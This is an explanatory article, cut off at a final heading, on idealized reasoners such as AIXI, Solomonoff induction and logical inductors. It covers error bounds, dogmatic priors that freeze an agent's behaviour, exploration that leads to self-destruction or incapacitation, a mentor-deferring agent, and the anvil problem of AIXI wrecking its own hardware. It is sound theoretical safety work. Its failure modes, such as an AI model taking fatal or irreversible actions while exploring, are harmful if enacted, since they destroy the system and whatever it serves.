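# What idealized agents such as AIXI would do: the disputes and their bearing on AI safety

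## What are AIXI, Solomonoff induction and logical inductors?

AIXI, Solomonoff induction and logical inductors are mathematical definitions of ideal reasoners. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, which extends that predictor to an agent that acts and collects rewards. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. A computer could run a logical inductor, but far too slowly to be useful.

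AI safety researchers use these definitions as stand-ins for very capable systems because they can prove theorems about them. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI and its relatives are models of rational behaviour, not intended as efficient or practical algorithms. Much of the disagreement over what these ideal reasoners would do depends on details of how they are defined.

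### Programs and the universal prior

In 1936 Alan Turing described a hypothetical computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Every serious attempt to define a step-by-step procedure has turned out to cover the same tasks that such machines can carry out. Some Turing machines, called universal, can simulate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. An ordinary computer is nearly a universal Turing machine, lacking only the endless memory. Once we fix a universal machine U, a program is a string of bits on U's input tape.

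Programs give a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and any program for it has to contain more or less the whole number. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by no more than a fixed constant, which does little harm in prediction but can do a great deal in action.

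Solomonoff turned length into probability. Suppose that U's input tape holds the results of fair coin flips. How likely is it that the output begins with the string x? Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), since every flip has to land the right way, so the answer is a sum over programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

The universal prior M assigns x the sum of the weights of the programs for x, where each added bit halves a program's weight. The sum includes only minimal programs, those with no surplus bits at the end, to avoid double counting. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so M(x) is at least that large.

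Solomonoff induction updates this prior on the data. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) divided by M(x). Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs have an output that begins this way. One is 5 bits long and prints 0 next; the other is 9 bits long and prints 1. Their weights are 2^(−5), or 16/512, and 2^(−9), or 1/512. The 5-bit program therefore has 16/17 of the total weight, and the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 94%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the 5-bit program is eliminated and the 9-bit program has all the remaining weight. Learning consists only of eliminating programs whose output contradicts the data, which raises the shares of the programs that remain. In a real case infinitely many programs remain at every stage, but the calculation works the same way.

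The scheme also works for random processes. M can equivalently be written as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses, ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), where w(ν) is the starting weight of hypothesis ν. One such hypothesis is that the data are flips of a coin with a particular bias, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers its weight after each flip.

Some of the programs that contribute to M print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. Suppose we add to the example a 7-bit program that prints only 0101. The weights are now 16, 4 and 1 parts in 512, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/21 and 1 a probability of 1/21. The remaining 4/21 goes to no next symbol at all. This makes M a semimeasure, an assignment whose total may fall short of one. Formally, the value of a string is at least the sum of the values of its one-symbol extensions, whereas an ordinary probability measure requires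 equality. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that when the predictor is part of an agent, the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies. Their proofs don't depend on which reading is chosen, and they regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device. The probabilities can also be rescaled to add up to one, which in the example restores 16/17 and 1/17.

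### How well Solomonoff induction predicts

The case for taking Solomonoff induction as an ideal rests on an error bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978. For a sequence x that some program generates without any randomness, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a version in three lines:

Σ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(x), summed over all times t

The bracket is the predictor's shortfall at time t, which is how far the probability it gave to the actual symbol fell below 1. The square of the shortfall is at most −½ times the natural logarithm of that probability. Summing these logarithms over time gives the logarithm of the product of the step-by-step probabilities, and that product is the probability M gives to the whole sequence. This probability is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for the sequence contributes that much. The sum of the squared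 shortfalls is therefore finite, so the shortfalls must shrink to zero.

The same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the running product at least halves. The product starts at one and cannot drop below 2^(−K(x)), so this can happen at most K(x) times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence is infinite.

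Solomonoff's own theorem covers random sequences. Let μ be the true probability distribution, and suppose that some program computes it. Then

Σ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant

where E is the average over the sequences that μ generates. In words: add up, over all time, the expected squared gap between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 0 and the true probability, and the total comes to no more than about 0.35 times the number of bits in the shortest description of the truth. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats this as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The bound limits the total and leaves the timing open. Nothing in it stops a mistake from arriving after a billion good predictions.

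The bound also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Writers in this field also say that the prior must contain a grain of truth. If μ is not computable, K(μ) is not finite and the bound guarantees nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that Bayesian agents typically function well only when this assumption holds. They consider it a rather weak assumption here, since the hypotheses include everything a program can approximate from below. That seems right for a predictor that observes its environment without affecting it, but it is less obviously right when the reasoner's own actions are part of what it has to predict.

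### AIXI

Hutter's agent works in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a number rₖ, the reward. If the agent knew the true environment μ, choosing well would be a matter of calculation: work out the expected total reward of each course of action and take the best. AIXI performs that calculation with a universal prior over environments in place of the unknown μ. The action it selects in cycle k is

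aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The brackets after each "max" and Σ contain the variable over which it runs. The symbols mean the following:

- m is the last cycle the agent cares about, its horizon. Other versions have no last cycle and instead discount later rewards.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the horizon.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the universal prior for environments. It is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all environment programs q that return the percepts e₁…eₘ when they receive the actions a₁…aₘ. The percepts and actions before cycle k are the ones that really occurred, so a program that conflicts with the past contributes nothing.
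- Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next.
- Each "max" picks the best action at that point, and "arg max" returns the action itself and not its value.

AIXI averages each action's reward over all the surviving environment programs before it chooses, rather than picking the likeliest program and acting as if it were true. Suppose that two programs survive, one of 5 bits and one of 9, so that they again hold 16/17 and 1/17 of the weight. In the 5-bit environment, the action "left" always gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0. In the 9-bit environment, "left" gives 0 and "right" gives 10. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 16/17 for "left" and 10/17 for "right", so AIXI goes left. If "right" gave 20 in the 9-bit environment, its expected reward would be 20/17 and AIXI would choose it, despite assigning a 94% probability to getting nothing.

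If AIXI has two cycles and the long shot pays 10 again, a fixed plan of going left twice is worth 32/17. But the second "max" is inside the first average, so the second action can depend on the first reward. If "left" pays 1, AIXI goes left again; if it pays 0, only the 9-bit environment remains possible, and AIXI switches to "right" and collects 10. That policy is worth 42/17, while starting with "right" would be worth 36/17. AIXI therefore goes left first, and the 42/17 already includes the value of what it will learn by doing so. Hutter's formula contains no separate instruction to explore. The exploration it produces may not be enough for the agent to learn to act well, because the error bound for prediction has no equally strong counterpart for action.

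Hutter models the agent and the environment as separate Turing machines. Each writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access. This makes AIXI a Cartesian agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. A robot or a data centre is instead an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about, so events in that world can change or destroy the hardware it reasons with. The anvil problem, the worry that AIXI would wreck its own hardware, arises from this mismatch between the Cartesian model and embedded machines.

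### Computable, limit-computable and uncomputable

A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any accuracy we ask for and then stop, and uncomputable if no program can, however long it runs. The classic uncomputable problem is deciding whether any given program will ever halt.

Limit-computable problems fall between the two. A problem is limit-computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, without a signal that it has settled. One example is guessing whether a program halts. One can start with "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right in every case, but while it is "no", there is no way to tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on computability, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give a provisional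 answer of unknown quality.

The universal prior M is limit-computable but not computable. We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever its output turns out to begin with x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but we can't generally tell how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print x and add a large amount. Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical work.

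AIXI's hypotheses are environments that programs can approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments, so they do not include a world that contains AIXI and is affected by its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat an AIXI-like agent that tries to predict its own actions as facing an unrealizable problem, in which the usual guarantees no longer hold.

Hutter defined AIXItl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn. In every cycle it then runs all the programs that passed and follows the one that outputs the highest expected reward. Hutter showed that AIXItl does at least as well as any rival within the same limits, on a ranking that counts only the reward a rival can provably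 earn. Its computing time is of the order of t·2^l, which is about 10^30 times t when l is 100 bits, so AIXItl is computable but far too slow to run in practice.

### Logical inductors

Solomonoff induction and AIXI assume that the reasoner knows what every program will output, but any real reasoner is uncertain about this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1+1=2. The laws of probability forbid giving a statement less credence than another statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even without calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for a standard of good reasoning that a reasoner could meet before doing such calculations.

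Their standard takes the form of a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every share each day, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes proofs one after another. Traders buy or sell shares based on the prices. A trader may follow any strategy that a reasonably fast program can produce, meaning a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

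A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Their example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share each day risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then makes a sure profit of 50 cents on every later purchase. Its total risk is therefore finite, while its profit keeps growing. A logical inductor is a market, or sequence of probabilities, that no trader of this kind can exploit.

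Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover by constructing one. Their method lists all the eligible traders and combines them into one trading firm, giving each a fixed budget and later ones smaller stakes. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades. For such prices to exist, a trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above leaves no stable price. A trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling does nothing at some price in between.

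That requirement implies that prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear until much later. Each possible value of a late digit of π gets a probability of about 10%, provided that no fast method predicts the digit. The requirement doesn't guarantee that prices converge quickly. No computable formula gives the number of days until the price of a provable sentence comes close to $1, because such a formula could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. "Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

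Unlike Solomonoff induction and AIXI, logical inductors are computable. People still discuss the three together, partly because of a direct mathematical link. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state a theorem about sentences whose truth the background theory does not constrain. Such sentences can encode any string of bits, and the limiting probability that a logical inductor gives to a string is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the universal prior gives it. In the limit, a logical inductor can therefore serve the same purpose as Solomonoff induction. It is also an ideal in the same sense as the other two, because it is a definition with provable properties and no practical implementation. But a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It has no actions or rewards, so anyone who wants to know what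 it "would do" must first add a rule for making decisions.

### Three kinds of claim about an ideal agent

Arguments about what these reasoners would do mix theorems with other kinds of claims. The theorems include Solomonoff's error bound and the convergence of a logical inductor's prices. A theorem cannot turn out to be false, but it may not apply. Solomonoff's bound, for example, does not help when the true environment is not computable.

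Other claims are derived informally from AIXI's definition, by considering which programs would carry the most weight in some situation and inferring how the agent would act. The claim that AIXI would destroy its own hardware began this way. Such reasoning can be persuasive but wrong, because the formula sums over infinitely many programs and nobody has listed the ones that matter. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Researchers had "usually assumed (but not proven)" that this variant would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it fails to learn under some action sequences, but that it succeeds in deterministic environments after a change to the prior. They could not say whether the variant would ever choose the action sequences under which it fails to learn.

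The remaining claims are guesses that a system a laboratory could build would behave like the ideal because it roughly imitates it. Whether they are right depends on what the builders replaced. When Aslanides and colleagues put agents of the AIXI family on a computer, they cut the planning horizon to a finite number of steps and estimated the averages by random sampling. They also could not list all the possible worlds, even though their worlds were small grids of tiles. A six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile has 2^36 layouts, about 70 billion, too many to hold in memory. In one set of experiments, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about where the rewards were. The behaviour of such an agent may reflect the universal formula or the short list of worlds that its designers chose.

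## Is AIXI guaranteed to learn to act well?

AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to act well. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments AIXI stops exploring too early and never learns to act as well as it could. Later work showed that the choice of universal machine, which makes little difference to a predictor, can determine everything an agent does. More exploration only partly solves this, because an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something fatal.

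### Changing the universal machine

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if it is given a compiler, a fixed program that translates between the two. If the compiler is c bits long, the shortest program for a string is at most c bits longer on the new machine than on the old one, a result called the invariance theorem. Solomonoff induction's limit of K(x) wrong guesses on a non-random sequence therefore rises by at most c, so with a 500-bit compiler the predictor might make 500 more mistakes in all.

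The constant matters in the short run. Leike and Hutter note that on a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors. But the predictor eventually recovers, because it sees the correct symbol after every wrong guess.

An agent doesn't get this correction for actions it never takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward it will earn converges to the truth as long as it follows its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). The proof doesn't cover the reward it would have earned by acting differently. Nobody has found an invariance theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter concluded from a set of counterexamples that there cannot be one.

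### The dogmatic prior

Their main counterexample starts from any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Rewards are scaled so that the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent's actions match π. After the first departure from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then mix the two:

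ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight. (The weights add up to less than one, which a semimeasure allows.) Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

If ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so ν has 99.01% of the total weight and ξ has 0.99%. Suppose doing nothing has an expected value of 0.3, while pressing a button would in fact bring a reward of 1 in every cycle. Pressing the button is worth 0 under ν, where it leads to hell, and at most 1 under ξ. Its expected value is therefore at most 0.0099, which is less than 0.3, so AIXI does nothing.

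The calculation is the same a million cycles later. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they gave different probabilities to what happened, and ν and ξ agree on every percept that follows from doing nothing. The share of ν therefore stays at 99.01%. Only pressing the button could lower it, and AIXI will not press the button while ν has that share. Leike and Hutter prove that π's action remains the only optimal one as long as the expected value of following π is above ε. If the expected value is lower, the agent has little to lose and may stop following π.

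The policy π can be quite bad. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. Its value is about 1/3, far above ε, so AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average.

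There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the current cycle does learn to predict bits, because no threat about the future can deter it. If its horizon grows without limit, AIXI also learns to act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can get back to any state from any other.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, for an agent that maximizes reward over only the first m cycles. If there are two possible actions, every program on their machine begins with m extra bits, one for each cycle. Each bit either leaves that cycle's action unchanged or swaps it for the other. Averaged over all settings of these bits, the probabilities of the agent's percepts don't depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from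 taking any actions at all.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines used to define the dogmatic and indifference priors unnatural. The examples show that a universal prior can produce terrible behaviour, but they leave open whether AIXI would behave this way if its programs were written in, say, C++.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result holds for every universal prior, including the dogmatic one, which already suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

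Suppose that policy B gets more reward than policy A in some environment. The two policies must then choose differently after some shared history. Another environment could reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes A's choice, and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B there, so B does not dominate A. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". Every policy has one against each policy that beats it somewhere, so no policy is dominated. Buddy environments need only finitely many states, so the criterion would still rule out no policies in much smaller classes of environments.

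AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, provided that the agent and the measure use the same machine. The measure is a policy's average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI maximizes this average, so it comes first more or less by definition. When the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result for AIXI remained that was both nontrivial and independent of the machine. AIXI is still the best policy under its own prior, but that gives people who don't share the prior little reason to favor it.

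### Does AIXI explore enough?

One could instead ask that an agent eventually act as well as one that knew the environment from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard, both based on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero over time in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in each of them, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

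Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in 2010 with a proof that applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the reason with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that this time never comes and a 25% probability that it has already come, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the risky action once at the start, and returning to the safe one if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore.

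Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns probability 102/103 to the payoff never coming. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts paying at step 200, the agent will forgo half the available reward forever, even though each of its decisions was correct given its beliefs.

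Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, whether AIXI's or another agent's, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, given a computable discount function. In their example, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a good agent must eventually go for long stretches without playing "down". A second environment is identical until such a stretch begins, after which a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this and loses at least a quarter of the maximum value. Even weak asymptotic optimality is impossible for a policy that is both deterministic and computable, because some computable environment runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the policy doesn't choose.

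The argument against strong optimality depends on the agent eventually stopping its exploration, but an agent that randomizes need not stop. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often even though its rate of exploration falls to zero. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this fact to define Inq, an agent that is more likely to pursue a course of exploration the more it expects to learn from it. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that it doesn't become ever more farsighted. Leike and Hutter had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but it is now known to be impossible only for deterministic agents such as AIXI.

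### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent that enters an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it was unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem is worse than a loophole in the definition. Their theorem requires the No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the true environment, the agent's prospects never approach the maximum reward forever. The theorem says that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The event they have in mind is the agent's destruction. An event is inaccessible if, after some point,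 the agent has no recurring opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent only ever tries some course of action 12 times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the thirteenth try, which brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes that try, everything it sees is compatible with both environments. To be guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, including this one, it has to make the thirteenth try, and by the same argument the fourteenth, and so on. The No Heaven Assumption matters because an agent that already expected nearly maximal rewards forever would have almost nothing to gain from another try.

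Suppose some plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such plans stop being available. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. They also prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

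The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before it is destroyed or disabled. It also doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to give up on exploration looks reasonable, since further exploration may not be worth the risk. AIXI could still fall into a trap it didn't recognize, for example by dropping an anvil on its own hardware. But the usual complaint that AIXI explores too little has to be weighed against the proof that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal eventually destroys or disables an agent.

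They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor. The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers.

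### Choosing a better prior

If bad machines cause dogmatic agents, the obvious response is to choose a natural machine, but nobody has managed to define "natural". In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stable distribution over machines he was looking for does not exist. Another suggestion is to require short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but as Leike and Hutter object, this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

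Their figures also suggest that a limit on compiler length would exclude dogmas about simple policies less easily than dogmas about complicated ones. With ε = 0.01, running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits. The compiler in the other direction has to describe π, ε and the reference machine, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

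One could also give the agent a large body of data before it starts to act. A record in which somebody departed from π and still received rewards would refute ν. This helps if the machine is already fixed and the record contradicts its dogma. It doesn't help against every machine, because another prior can give most of its weight to an environment that fits the data perfectly but where the punishments begin after the record ends.

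Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They accept that every learner needs some initial bias, and that past experience cannot justify it without assuming another bias. They propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible from an information vantage point, which they formalize as a universal machine U with access to a tape q. The tape contains all the information available to the learner, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. For a reader who has a copy of *Hamlet*, "Text of Hamlet" is a short description of the whole play. Similarly, a program that can look things up in q may be short even if it uses a great deal of knowledge. If another machine is more suitable than U, q can contain an interpreter for it, so the choice of U matters less.

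They prove a bound on regret, which is how much worse the resulting predictor M^q does than a rival. Loss here is the logarithm of one over the probability that a predictor gave to the data. For any rival with program p and any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of rival ≤ MI^q(p : x), up to a constant that depends only on U

where MI^q(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what is already in q. A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if someone built part of the answer into it. A rival that contains endless random bits unrelated to the data gains nothing from them.

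This is a good answer to the question of which machine a predictor should use. It doesn't carry over to action, because even the dogmatic prior ξ′ predicts nearly as well as ξ on any history that follows π. It gives the percepts just over half the probability that ξ gives them, so its total loss is less than one bit greater, however long the history. A rich vantage point might still help in practice by shortening the programs for realistic environments, which would give those environments more weight, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove nothing about which actions would follow. A prior can also go wrong by being malign, which would let beings inside its hypotheses steer the predictions.

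### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI and the other established universal agents learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIQI, an agent that doesn't learn such a model. For each action, AIQI predicts its future reward directly from the history, using a Bayesian mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

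Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 its value eventually stays within about ε of the best achievable value, where ε can be as small as one likes. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this in all computable environments when ε is below ¼. They also show that AIQI comes within ε of the best value under a universal prior, which AIXI attains by definition. The same method repairs an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment, provided that Self-AIXI also explores at random.

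The main assumption is a "grain of truth", which means that AIQI's predictors must include the correct one. But the correct prediction depends on what AIQI will do, which in turn depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Programs with access to the oracle must then be able to estimate the environment. The proof also requires discounting at least as steep as a constant factor per step.

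AIXI still has one advantage over AIQI. Given a history produced by another agent's actions, AIXI will learn to act optimally from that history whenever any policy could. AIQI may not, because it learns how much reward each action led to when the other agent chose the later actions.

AIQI's guarantee also leaves it exposed to traps. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allows an exploration rate of up to 0.001. If AIQI has ten actions and explores at that rate, it picks any given one at random about once in 10,000 cycles, and it never stops exploring. If one of the ten would destroy it, AIQI will eventually take that action. The theorem will still hold, because no policy could do better once AIQI is destroyed.

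## Would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

Nobody has proved whether AIXI would destroy its own hardware. The claim that it would, known as the anvil problem, began as an informal argument from AIXI's definition. AIXI researchers have disputed most of the steps, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same definition. Some of the disagreement arose because the definition doesn't settle what AIXI does after somebody has interfered with its actions. It is also unclear whether the probability missing from a semimeasure stands for death.

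### The anvil argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the anvil problem. Rob Bensinger gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and an invented defender of AIXI. In Bensinger's scenario, engineers somehow obtain a computer powerful enough to run AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and in one, AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to find out what will happen.

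The argument has four premises:

- **Missing hypothesis.** None of AIXI's hypotheses is a world in which a physical computer produces AIXI's choices. AIXI is uncomputable, so no environment program can contain it. The computable version, AIXItl, has the same problem because it is too large to be on its own list of programs.
- **Undamaged planning.** AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action in every later cycle. Each "max" in Hutter's formula stands for a future choice by an agent in perfect working order.
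- **Unexpected death.** AIXI gives little weight to the possibility that its percepts will end, because programs that stop are longer than programs that carry on.
- **A reason to try.** An agent that sees no special danger in the anvil may drop it for the sake of some possible reward.

AIXI's defenders accept that the hypothesis is missing, since this follows from the definitions. They deny that AIXI needs it.

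### Can AIXI learn about its own hardware?

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument. One agreed that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but suspected that no agent can. An agent needs to know how its observations and rewards depend on what it does, and AIXI is designed to learn this.

Hutter's view is similar, according to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the problem with him. Just as a person writing on paper can see the words and the hand holding the pen, AIXI could watch its own actions through a camera and model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its choices. The defender in Bensinger's dialogue goes further and suggests adding a scanner that reports the state of every transistor.

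Bensinger replies that even with a perfect model of its hardware, AIXI could not take into account that damage to its memory chips would change its future choices, because Hutter's formula has no way to express this. AIXI could predict every reading from a sensor pointed at the chips and still plan as if it would make those choices with its memories intact.

That reply seems correct, but the damage would have other effects that AIXI can represent. In one possible environment program, when an anvil hits the computer, the arm stops responding, the camera goes black and the reward is 0 from then on. Under this hypothesis, AIXI would continue to choose actions forever, with no effect. Although the hypothesis is wrong about death, an agent that held it would avoid anvils. The anonymous specialist made the same point, seeing no real distinction between an end to all observations and an endless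 observation of "black" with a fixed low reward.

AIXI might also get evidence about the effects of losing its hardware without being destroyed. Another reader imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, all sharing data. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act there. After a few such losses, it would have good evidence that losing all the machines would leave it with no influence anywhere.

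Bensinger doubts that AIXI would generalize this way. It might expect to keep affecting the world by some other means, and perhaps to lift heavier objects once its clumsy robot body was gone. He compares this to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete destruction of the brain frees it.

Hutter draws the opposite lesson from human dualists. For most of history, people believed in an immaterial soul, and they mostly got along fine. Their example shows that an agent can survive with a false theory of its own mind, but people are also protected by pain, an inborn wariness of heights and snakes, and parental supervision. AIXI lacks these protections unless its engineers supply them. One reader of the dialogue remarked that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them.

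### How probable must death be?

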